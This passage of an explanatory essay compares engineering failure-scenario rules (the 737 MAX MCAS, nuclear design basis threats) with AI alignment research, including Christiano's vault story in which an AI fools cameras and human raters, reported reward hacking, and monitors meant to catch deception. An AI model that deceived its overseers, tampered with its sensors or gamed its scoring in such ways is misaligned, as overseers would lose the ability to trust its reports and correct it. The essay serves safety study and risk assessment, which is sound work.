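Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the crashes as an egregious example of a failure in setting requirements, because the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor "were not dealt with".

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing added a program called MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

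Boeing's engineers considered the possibility that MCAS would move the stabiliser when it shouldn't. For normal flight, they classified this as a major failure condition, two steps below catastrophic. A major condition may occur as often as once in 100,000 flight hours, and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe doesn't apply to it. That classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

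The rating depended on what pilots would do. Boeing assumed they would notice the nose dropping and start to correct it within about four seconds. Boeing also assumed that if the problem continued, they would cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as they had already learned to do for other faults. There was some support for this, because the crew on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault, cut the power and landed safely, although an extra pilot happened to be in the cockpit to help. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

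When Boeing tested its assumption, the simulator moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real aircraft, one bad reading also triggered a stall warning that shook a pilot's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to find the cause among several misleading signs. Boeing had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one because it assumed pilots would fully correct each of them. MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot's correction, and on the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand.

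The hazard had also grown during development. In the original design, MCAS would act only if the aircraft was in a hard manoeuvre and at a steep angle, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later dropped the manoeuvre condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but kept the same hazard rating.

The engineers had listed the scenario but described it too narrowly to see how bad it was. Because they rated it major, they didn't have to do the detailed failure analysis required for a catastrophic condition, and that analysis might have shown that the rating was wrong. Any method that uses a severity rating to decide how rigorous the analysis must be has this weakness. Engineers can reduce it by tracing what each faulty sensor would do to the whole cockpit before they rate the result, and by doing so again when the design changes.

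After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. The corrected software compares both sensors and acts only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle. The FAA's 2024 guidance asks manufacturers to verify any crew action their safety analysis depends on. The accompanying rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardises the criteria for assessing flight controls, engines and other systems.

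### An adversary chooses the scenario

A design fault can go unnoticed for years, but only an attacker looks for the moment when a failure would do the most harm. Imagine a fence with ten sections, of which nine stop 99% of intruders and one stops only half. An intruder who picks a section at random will get through about 6% of the time. One who has studied the fence will pick the weak section and get through half the time. Making the nine good sections perfect would cut the random intruder's chance to 5% but leave the informed intruder's unchanged.

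The same problem affects backups. Two independent safeguards may rarely fail together by chance, but a saboteur who knows the plant can disable both at once. An AI system working against its designers could do something similar.

Past attacks show which weapons and methods people have used, but they are a poor guide to how often or where future attacks will happen. A decade without attacks on a guarded site may mean that the guards deterred attackers or that nobody was interested in attacking. If the owner then cuts the number of guards, the old rate no longer applies.

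Attacks have no ordinary failure rate, so safety rules have usually left them out. FAA guidance requires manufacturers to consider external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of those events excludes sabotage. The NRC's 1986 numerical safety goals also exclude sabotage. The NRC's reason was that there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk" (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021, *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*, Idaho National Laboratory). The NRC nevertheless described the risk as very low and relied on fixed security requirements to keep it low. Leaving sabotage out was more honest than inventing a frequency, but it means that a plant can meet the goals without anyone having shown that its total risk is low.

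Smith and colleagues discuss ways to compare attack scenarios without estimating their frequency. One method, which they compare to Farmer's line, ranks scenarios by how difficult they would be to carry out and how much harm they would do. Difficulty is easier to judge than frequency, because an engineer can count the locks an attacker would have to get past and the people and tools the attack would require. The ranking also stays useful after the attacker has seen the plans. But a scenario that is difficult for a few amateurs may be easy for trained soldiers, so someone still has to decide what kind of attacker to assume.

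### The design basis threat

The NRC makes that decision by defining a *design basis threat*, the attacker that a plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. The definition is in 10 CFR 73.1. The NRC issued stricter orders after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then revised the rule in 2007. For sabotage, the rule describes well-trained and dedicated attackers who are willing to kill and to die. They may come as one group or several, and may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from someone who works at the plant. The threat also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. The public version doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs, which the NRC sends to plant owners in protected documents. About every three years, the NRC tests each plant's guards with a mock attack.

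A design basis threat is a bounding scenario and, like the largest pipe break, it can miss the worst case. Guards who can defeat a large group can usually defeat a smaller one with the same equipment, but two attackers, one of them a trusted employee, may do more damage than ten strangers. The rule therefore describes several kinds of attack and includes help from an insider.

The NRC has changed the threat mostly in response to events. In the 1980s it considered requiring plants to defend against truck bombs and decided not to. In February 1993 a man drove his car through the gate at Three Mile Island and into the turbine building. He had no bomb, but less than three weeks later terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the threat the following year. A truck bomb attack on a reactor had been just as physically possible in the 1980s, but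 the two events made it much harder to dismiss.

### Enemy states and aircraft

Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses applicants from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The AEC adopted it in 1967, while considering an application to build reactors at Turkey Point in Florida. An opponent had argued that the plant should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The AEC replied that defending the country was the government's job, and that designing reactors to survive military weapons was impractical. A federal appeals court upheld the rule the next year.

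The AEC was deciding who should be responsible for preventing such an attack, so it did not have to claim that one was incredible. The exclusion does not show that these attacks are unlikely, and Russian forces attacked and captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022. The boundary is also unclear, because a terrorist group may count as an enemy but send so few people that guards could stop them.

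The September 2001 attacks raised the same question about aircraft. Analysts can use flight paths and crash records to estimate how often an airliner might hit a nuclear plant by accident, but they can't use those records to predict which target a hijacker will choose. In its 2007 rule, the NRC left deliberate aircraft crashes out of the design basis threat, reasoning that airport security and the armed forces were better placed to prevent them than a plant's own guards. Critics challenged the decision, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2009.

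The NRC still addressed the consequences. In 2002 it had ordered existing plants to prepare for losing large areas to explosions or fire, using whatever equipment was available. In 2009 it required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner. They had to show that, with little reliance on operators, the core would stay cool or the containment intact, and the used fuel would be protected. The NRC classed the crash as beyond the design basis, so designers could use realistic assumptions. They could meet the requirement partly by moving walls and separating equipment before the plant was built. Making such changes to a finished plant is expensive, which largely explains why the NRC treated existing and new reactors differently.

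### Evidence or affordability

The NRC has described the design basis threat as the largest threat against which a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend. Critics think this lets the defender's budget determine the size of the assumed attack. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised the threat after 2001. NRC staff had drafted changes using intelligence about terrorists, then dropped or reduced some of the weapons after the nuclear industry objected. The auditors generally approved of how the staff had assessed intelligence, but warned that the process made the threat appear to be based on what the industry considered feasible to defend against.

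Campaigners made the same complaint about the number of attackers a plant must defend against. A 2004 petition asked the NRC to set it at nineteen or more, because nineteen hijackers took part in the attacks of September 2001, but the NRC did not adopt that figure. A terrorist group has no reason to limit itself to a force that a utility can afford to defend against, and an attack on a reactor could be over before soldiers or a large police force arrived.

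The industry has arguments besides saving money. Private guards can't legally own many military weapons, and few people want a company to run an army. Intelligence agencies can seldom predict how many people will take part in an attack, so any assumed number is partly a judgment. Reactors were already better protected than most chemical plants, and an attacker who finds one target too difficult can choose another. Past some point, money for more guards at a reactor would protect the public better if it were spent elsewhere.

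Both sides have a point because the design basis threat uses one description to record both how strong an attack might come and how strong an attack the owner must defeat. The first is a question for intelligence analysts, and the cost of defence has no bearing on it. The second is a policy decision that can properly take cost into account. If the NRC recorded the two separately, the difference between them would be the part of the threat that the government has undertaken to deal with, and exercises could test whether soldiers or police would arrive in time. When the industry's objections change the first answer as well as the second, that difference disappears from the record and nobody has to plan for it.

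## How alignment researchers judge failure stories, and what each engineering rule would say

The NRC could study past attacks when it described the attacker that a nuclear plant must defeat. AI alignment researchers had much less evidence in 2021, because the systems that worried them most did not exist yet. That year Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a way to judge training methods without estimating how likely each failure was.

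Christiano thinks of a training method that might keep an AI system aligned, then tries to tell a plausible story in which that method produces a system that deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. If anyone can tell such a story, he rejects the method and looks for another. He also rejects a method if it would make the system much more expensive or less capable than an unsafe one, since developers would then be tempted to build the unsafe one.

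This is a demanding standard, but it can speed up research. It is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how a large neural network trained with it would usually behave. A simple imaginary case is enough to reject a method, because the method should work there too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give another reason for the standard, similar to engineers' concern about cliff edges. A method that keeps a human-level system safe might fail soon after systems become more capable, leaving researchers too little time to replace it.

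### Tampering with the cameras

One of Christiano's stories concerns training by human feedback, in which people rate an AI's plans and the AI learns to choose plans they would rate highly. Christiano and colleagues set the story in a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers, but people can't operate them well enough, so they train an AI to do it:

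1. The AI learns to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions.
2. People watch the predicted videos and rate them. The AI then searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.
3. Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, so they have only the video to judge by.
4. One of these sequences swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show a false picture. The predicted video looks perfect, so the AI carries out the plan.

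In Christiano's more general version, the AI first gathers resources in ways that people can't detect, then uses them to create a false picture that looks better than anything it could really achieve. This can happen without any part breaking. Christiano thought such tampering was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain. He rejected training by human feedback alone because he could find no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world, and his method doesn't depend on his estimate of how likely the tampering is.

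### Testing a story by adding detail

Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows, by filling in the details, that it isn't. For example, the AI might deceive people by changing some settings to create a security hole that nobody understands, then sending an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. Its job might have been to design a computing cluster, and it might have corrupted the tests that measured the cluster's speed. If the details contradict each other, he revises the story or drops it.

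Christiano gives an example of a story that failed this test. He was considering a proposal to search for a model of the world that people could understand and use to help predict what the cameras would show. In his failure story, the best model described everything as atoms. It predicted the video well but contained nothing that people could recognise as a diamond or a robber. This story was impossible because a computer can't run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But he repaired it by supposing that the AI reasoned in larger units that were still unfamiliar to people. He found no contradiction in that version, so he went back to looking for a better method.

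Critics can object that a story of this kind could be told about any method. The designers overlooked some circumstance, the AI learned a rule that works everywhere else, and then the circumstance arose. Nothing known about the world rules this out. Christiano responds by asking what rule the AI learned and why it would lead to disaster in that circumstance. He can't demand every detail because a model may have billions of parameters, so he asks for more detail a limited number of times before he accepts the story. He agrees that this takes discretion.

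His test therefore relies on judgment, as the AEC's reviews did, but anyone who wants to leave out a story has to find something wrong with it.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe the method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker, who looks for a case where the proposal fails. The obvious repair for the vault is to add cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a good precaution, but a sufficiently capable system might deceive every sensor.

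The builder tries instead to get at what the AI has worked out. If it correctly predicts that tampering will produce a certain picture, its calculations must somehow include the tampering. So the builder adds a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The difficulty is in training the reporter to answer honestly:

- The builder trains it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. The breaker points out that it might learn to give whatever answer a person would give after watching the video. It would score perfectly on the simple cases, then report that the diamond was safe whenever the tampering was good enough to deceive people.
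- The builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and supply the true answers. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to answer like an extremely careful human observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands.
- The builder uses AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training may discover useful patterns much more cheaply than assistants can explain them, so this could cost far more than training the original AI.

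The breaker doesn't have to show that any of this is likely. One test case assumes that the AI reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of events linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues still require a training method to work if the AI reasons this way, "regardless of how likely that is".

Christiano defends such simple cases by arguing that a method that fails on simple reasoning probably won't work on complicated reasoning. He accepts that success on simple reasoning doesn't guarantee success on complicated reasoning. The Bayes net is therefore useful for rejecting methods, but it isn't a bounding scenario, because a method that survives it could still fail in the other scenarios.

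### Assumptions that work like a design basis

When every method Christiano can think of fails and he can't find a contradiction in the stories, he may adopt an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. One example is the "strategy-stealing" assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies a misaligned AI might use to gain influence.

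He works out another in *Low Stakes Alignment*, where he assumes that no small number of decisions can do much harm. An AI can't seize resources or corrupt its own training before people have collected new data and retrained it. Suppose that ρ is the most that one bad decision can cost, *k* is the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes effect, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned AI, to about

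ρ × k × √T.

Suppose a purchasing program can lose at most $10 on a decision and makes 1,000 decisions before retraining takes effect. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the formula limits the total loss over 100 million decisions to $100 million, or $1 per decision. Over ten billion decisions, the limit falls to ten cents per decision, because the total grows more slowly than the number of decisions. But if the program could lose a trillion dollars on one decision, the limit would be too large to be useful.

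Christiano can't prove that neural networks achieve this, because the standard proof covers only simpler learning problems, but he expects something similar to hold. The assumption excludes a sudden seizure of every camera, but the situation could still deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

The low-stakes assumption works like a design basis because it states which failures a training method must withstand and which it may ignore. But Christiano makes the assumption to solve part of the problem first and expects researchers to return to sudden catastrophes later, whereas nobody may run a reactor while leaving the remaining accidents to be dealt with later.

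Another researcher asked whether Christiano would allow the assumption, supported by simulations and experiments, that the AI's predictions have a low risk of certain errors. Allowing it would introduce a frequency cutoff and the problem of showing that the risk is low.

His purpose also affects how much a mistaken rejection matters. Rejecting every reactor design would leave no nuclear power, but a researcher who rejects every training method may still learn where the problem is hardest from the stories that defeat them all. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that withstands every plausible story at 25% to 50%. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to suggest ways of training the reporter, ARC acknowledged that its failure cases "may or may not come up in practice".

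Wrongly accepting a method would matter much more if developers treated acceptance as permission to use it. Christiano expects, at best, some convincing arguments and several years of people trying and failing to think of a plausible failure story. He would still want extensive practical tests, which could reveal failures nobody had imagined, before using the method anywhere a failure would be catastrophic.

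### Reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks people often confuse different reasons for assuming the worst. He wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) after noticing that he had made this mistake himself.

The rarity of a flaw gives little comfort when an opponent is looking for it. Suppose ten clever people check every plan that a misaligned AI proposes, and one possible plan in 1,000 would do great harm without their noticing. If the AI picked plans at random, it would rarely pick one of these. But an AI that searches for one will probably find it, just as an intruder who knows a fence will use its weak section.

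Training is different because it isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. If one in 1,000 of the models it might produce is dangerous, and all are equally likely, the developer has a 0.1% chance of getting a dangerous one. If half are dangerous, the chance is 50%. Shlegeris argues that the proportion of dangerous models is what matters here, so reducing it is real progress. But once a misaligned model exists, blocking some of the strategies it could use to get through training achieves little if others remain.

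Even without an opponent, training doesn't pick models at random, so the share of bad models among all possible ones is only a starting point for estimating the risk. Training favours models that score well, and some bad ones may score very well. In the vault, a reporter that imitates human observers does as well as an honest one on every example that people label correctly, and better on those they label wrongly. Some readers of Christiano's proposal argued that most conceivable bridges would fall down, but the ones engineers build rarely do, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Others replied that this is reassuring only if somebody knows how to design a bridge that stands up.

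Researchers can also assume the worst to find a more general solution. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a code that works under that assumption also works when nobody is reading. Similarly, some alignment researchers assume they have no tools for looking inside a model, so that their method won't depend on such tools.

Another reason is to direct effort where it does the most good. Shlegeris supposes that the chance *p* of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as alignment research progresses. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 25 times as large when the chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. On this model, someone who thinks disaster unlikely can help most by concentrating on situations worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it likely can help most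 by concentrating on better ones.

Small dangers can also add up. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is likely to join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data, but he suspects there may be 100 stories about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%. He also mentions a general argument that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

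If someone objects that a story is far-fetched, the right reply depends on which reason the researcher has in mind. The table paraphrases Shlegeris's replies and adds the nearest engineering practice, a comparison he doesn't make.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" | Nearest engineering practice |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent is searching for a flaw | The search selects for strange actions. Show that nobody is searching, or that the bad actions don't exist or are too hard to find | Design basis threat |
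| Most of the possible models are bad | It isn't far-fetched. We should discuss how common the bad ones are | Frequency cutoff |
| We want a general solution | Perhaps, but a solution to this case will probably work in easier ones | Bounding accident |
| Effort helps most in bad situations | Perhaps, but this is where we can make the most difference | Setting research priorities |
| Many small dangers add up | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing them all | Limit on total frequency |

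Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris thanks for suggestions, separates the reasons to expect things to go badly from the reasons to work on cases in which they do. Someone can think the camera story unlikely and still have a good reason to work on it.

### The vault and the worst credible accident

Christiano would reject the plain version of the vault as soon as he accepted the camera story. The rest of this section is original analysis of what engineers who hold each of the four positions would decide about a vault that depends entirely on people rating predicted videos.

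Reviewers who design for the worst credible accident would first look for a mechanism. The camera story has one, and each step follows from how people trained the AI. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both seen models exploit flaws in how their work is scored. This behaviour is milder but similar, which also makes the story harder to dismiss.

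If the reviewers accepted the story, they would postulate a severe version in which the AI deceives every camera at once and nobody notices. The vault would fail the review because it has no other protection. Adding another camera wouldn't help, since the AI would deceive that one too. The owner would need something that still works when every picture is false, such as a guard who opens the vault each morning and tests the diamond. Regulators similarly required strong containment for reactors by assuming that the core had already melted.

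The reviewers would not know how capable an AI to assume. A pipe break in a reactor can be no larger than the largest pipe, but nothing in the vault's design limits how clever a plan can be. If they assume unlimited ability, the AI can deceive the guard too, and probably no design passes. If they assume it can only replay old video, a cheap clock in the camera's view might be enough. They would have to specify the AI's abilities much as the NRC specifies a design basis threat, but with less evidence about what the opponent can do.

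They also couldn't assume that a vault able to withstand clever deception would withstand ordinary mistakes, such as the AI taking a robber for a cleaner and opening the door. At Three Mile Island, protection against the largest pipe break didn't prevent a meltdown after a small leak.

### The vault and a frequency cutoff

Engineers who use frequency cutoffs would need to know how often an AI tampers with its cameras. Suppose that a regulator tolerates one catastrophic failure in 10,000 model-years, where a model-year is one copy of a model in service for one year. It shares this tolerance equally among 20 classes of failure, and camera tampering is one of them. (These figures are invented for illustration, and no regulator has set them.) The limit for each class is

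1/10,000 ÷ 20 = 5/1,000,000 per model-year.

By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free testing, a developer who wanted 95% confidence that tampering was rarer than this would need

3 ÷ (5/1,000,000) = 600,000 model-years

without a failure. One copy would take 600,000 years, but a million copies would take about seven months. That sounds achievable for a widely used model, but the copies share the same flaws. If tampering requires an opportunity that none of them has met yet, all million will have clean records, and all of them may fail when it arises.

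The record also depends on people noticing failures. Operators eventually find out if a reactor core melts, but if the vault's AI deceives the cameras, the people watching record a success. The developer could report 600,000 model-years without a failure even if tampering happened every week. To make the record useful, someone would have to check the diamonds by a method the AI couldn't influence.

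On this evidence, the engineers could neither exclude the story nor approve the vault. They might ask experts to estimate the rate instead, but they would have no data to show which estimate was right. A rate of once in 1,000 model-years would require protection against tampering, while a rate of once in ten million would not. The splitting problem would also recur, because the engineers would have no agreed way to count failure classes. Listing a false picture, a fake diamond and a bribed guard separately would make each look rarer.

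An aviation regulator might be able to reject the vault without knowing the failure rate. Aviation rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however rare the failure is, and one deceived camera is enough to lose the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a way to estimate such rates without waiting for failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view, describes the aim as using a model's internal structure to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, then training the model until the estimate is low enough. ARC's estimators must never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour.

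The researcher illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 100 numbers picked at random include 60 that score +1 and 40 that score −1. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. ARC's estimate presumes that the scores balance out and adjusts only for the numbers already checked, which gives 20 ÷ 2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. The presumption could be wrong, but the estimate does not extend a pattern from 100 numbers to the other billion. That matters for AI because a deceptive model may behave well in every case that people check.

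So far ARC has an estimator that is more efficient than sampling for simple networks, averaged over random settings of their weights. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to account for it. Engineers could not use this method to decide whether the vault meets a limit of five in a million.

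### The vault and unlisted failures

Engineers who prepare for accidents outside the design basis wouldn't have to decide whether the camera story is credible. If the owner couldn't trust the cameras, whether because of the AI, a robber or a dead battery, they would need a way to inspect the diamond without the AI's sensors, a switch that disconnects the AI from the doors, and staff who have practised running the vault by hand. The engineers might approve the vault with these additions even if they thought the story improbable.

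This verdict would be useful if the backups were independent of the AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the related question of whether alignment techniques, which researchers increasingly combine, might all fail under the same conditions.

The vault's AI could cause such a shared failure by searching for plans that get good ratings. A flood reaches the shed with the spare pump only if the shed is in its way. But if the morning inspection affects the ratings, the AI will favour plans that also satisfy the inspector, for example by supplying a better fake. The engineers would therefore need to know which backups the AI can predict and influence, and they may not be able to learn this from the vault's design.

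The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has considered a different kind of backup, which would check why the picture looks right. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting with pictures that people know to be genuine and looking for the normal reason the diamond appears in them. When a new prediction also shows the diamond, a test checks whether it appears for the same reason. If the picture depends on a false signal to the camera, the test should raise an alarm even though the picture looks perfect. But nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical claim, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

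The engineers would also need to know how much time the staff would have to respond. Monthly inspections by experts might catch an AI that weakened the vault gradually over a year. But if the AI could open every door within a minute of deceiving the cameras, the staff would have no time to use what they had practised. The low-stakes assumption excludes this fast failure, but the vault's owner would have to make the assumption true, perhaps by installing doors that take an hour to open.

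### The vault as a control problem

An analyst using STPA, Leveson's method, would start from the loss of the diamond. One hazard is that people approve a plan without knowing what it will do to the diamond. In the control diagram, people approve plans, the AI operates the vault's devices, and the camera shows people the picture they use for their next decision. The AI can also act on the camera, so it can change the information people use to control it. The analyst would include the camera story for this reason, however unlikely the story is.

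The analyst would then look for other ways people could approve a harmful plan. Even without tampering, a prediction could be wrong, or a tired person could rate a video without watching it closely. The designer could put the camera's wiring beyond the AI's reach to prevent a false signal. But a camera that works perfectly will still show a convincing fake diamond, so the designer would also have to ensure that people know whether the diamond is real.

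On this view the vault is unacceptable until the designer meets that requirement. But an analyst can identify a missing control without knowing whether anyone can build it. A requirement that an aircraft's brakes not rely on wheel speed alone gives the designer most of the solution. Meeting the vault's requirement again depends on the reporter, which Christiano and colleagues did not know how to train in a way that withstood every story the breaker could tell.

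The owner still has to protect the diamond in the meantime. Suppose the alternative to the AI is a night guard who often falls asleep. Rejecting the AI removes the risk of camera tampering but keeps the risk of an ordinary burglary, and the analysis doesn't establish which is greater. To choose between the AI and the guard, the owner needs at least a rough idea of how often each would lose the diamond.

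## Proposals to use engineering scenario criteria for AI

Since 2024, safety engineers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to choose failure scenarios for real AI systems. Most concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Governments and developers have also adopted some rules, though these leave much of the choice of scenarios to the developer.

### Design-basis events and threats

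Bloomfield and Rushby made the most direct proposal, at a conference on AI safety frameworks in November 2024. They work on critical systems such as aircraft controls and describe themselves as outsiders to AI. Earlier that year, 16 AI developers had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Bloomfield and Rushby objected that the commitments focused on malicious users and catastrophic harm without explaining how those cases were chosen. Well-known studies of AI in healthcare, law and education had found very different hazards.

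Researchers had also written scenarios about biological weapons and the undermining of democracy. Bloomfield and Rushby wanted a way to move from such illustrations to a necessary and sufficient set of scenarios. They suggested borrowing design-basis events and design-basis threats from nuclear engineering. Their approach resembles that of the early reactor reviewers, but they would also accept estimated distributions of events instead of bounding worst cases.

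They doubted that anyone could list enough AI events to cover the possibilities adequately, because the events can vary in so many ways. An engineer can rank floods by height but has no similar scale for comparing a cyberattack with a persuasion campaign.

They also wanted developers to study representative cases as well as the worst ones, since a minor fault can become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale. For example, a chatbot that does one dollar of harm in one out of every 10,000 conversations would do $100,000 of harm a day if it had a billion conversations a day. A list of catastrophes would not include this fault.

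Bloomfield and Rushby recommend planning for recovery from events outside the design basis, as nuclear engineers do with portable pumps. These events include unknown threats and known ones that people have dismissed as not credible. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the spare resources and connections that help with these events can make a system more expensive and worse at handling expected ones.

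They also recommend a "guard", a simple, thoroughly checked program that monitors the AI and can overrule it. The company and national frameworks they examined relied instead on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. A guard works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Checking isn't easier in Christiano's vault, where nobody can tell whether the picture of the diamond is genuine.

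### Fixed guarantees and probability estimates

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks, and they argue that AI should do the same. Their proposal resembles aviation's approach, which combines a frequency limit with a ban on single failures that would be catastrophic.

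Bloomfield and Rushby use civil reactors to show why a guarantee is worth having. A civil reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That is a much stronger argument than a calculation that a melted core would be very unlikely to form an explosive mass.

Such guarantees are hard to give for AI because developers don't design a model's internal logic. They fit billions of numbers to data, and mostly can't explain why the resulting model behaves as it does. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can prove. For now, the firmest guarantees concern a model's surroundings. For example, whatever a program has learned, it can't make payments if it has no connection to a bank.

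*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, also describes a method SaferAI developed for making the estimates. For a type of cyberattack, analysts estimate how often attackers try it, how likely they are to complete every step, and how much damage they do. The analysts start with historical data, then ask experts how much an AI model with certain test scores would change each figure. The method is close to an event tree and produces a range for the expected damage each year.

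Most such models treat the steps as independent. Suppose that an attack has five steps and a novice with AI help has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the novice completes all five about 3% of the time. But a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If a single skill decides all five steps, the chance could be close to 50%. An analyst who wants to allow for this has to consider every pair of steps, and the number of pairs grows quickly:

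n(n − 1)/2 = 10 pairs for 5 steps, and 45 pairs for 10 steps.

Jackson and colleagues report that estimating all these links can add more uncertainty than it removes, which is an argument for models with few steps.

### Probabilistic risk assessment with wide bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a workbook that guides an assessor from a list of hazards to a score. The assessor goes through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and access to the outside world, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each one at the highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and considers what harm becomes possible. The assessor has to cover harm from things the system does well, such as planning a fraud, and from things it does badly, such as misreading an instruction.

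Scenarios therefore enter the assessment because of what the system could do, and assessors give priority to those that look most severe. This is similar to choosing scenarios by hazard. Probabilities come in afterwards, and a simplified version of the calculation is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Wisakanto and colleagues don't trust anyone to supply precise values. Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, most of them a factor of ten wide, and one of six severity bands. Severity can be measured in deaths, money, lost jobs or damage to the environment. The workbook then looks up a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of the table looks like this, with the chance covering the whole period of the assessment, such as one year or five:

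| Chance of the scenario | 700 or more deaths | 40,000 or more deaths | 500 million or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 in a trillion or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the three probabilities in the formula are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.1. The scenario's probability is then 0.0002, or one in 5,000, and if it would kill 40,000 people, its risk level is 5. If the assessor had made each probability three times too low, the true probability would be 27 times as high, or about one in 185, but the level would rise only to 6. The bands keep guesses from looking more precise than they are, but they also hide large errors.

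A possible global catastrophe scores at least 6 unless the assessor puts it in the bottom band, which Wisakanto and colleagues label "provably impossible". An assessor therefore can't easily drop a disaster just because its calculated probability is tiny. But the table has no band between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. An assessor who thinks a global catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance must round it up to a 6 or down to a 0.

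The table's scores are also close to probability multiplied by consequence, without the extra strictness about large disasters that Farmer built into his line. At the bottom of their bands, a one-in-100 chance of 700 deaths and a one-in-100-million chance of 500 million deaths both score 6. The first works out at seven expected deaths and the second at five.

Splitting scenarios can also lower the score, because the workbook's report card uses the highest risk level among the scenarios and doesn't add up their probabilities. If an assessor divided the one-in-5,000 scenario into 100 equally likely variants, each would have a one-in-500,000 chance and the level would fall from 5 to 4. A careful reader could notice this, because the workbook also counts the scenarios in each cell of the table. The tool was still in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it, so there is little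 evidence yet about whether different teams would give the same system similar scores.

### STPA for frontier AI

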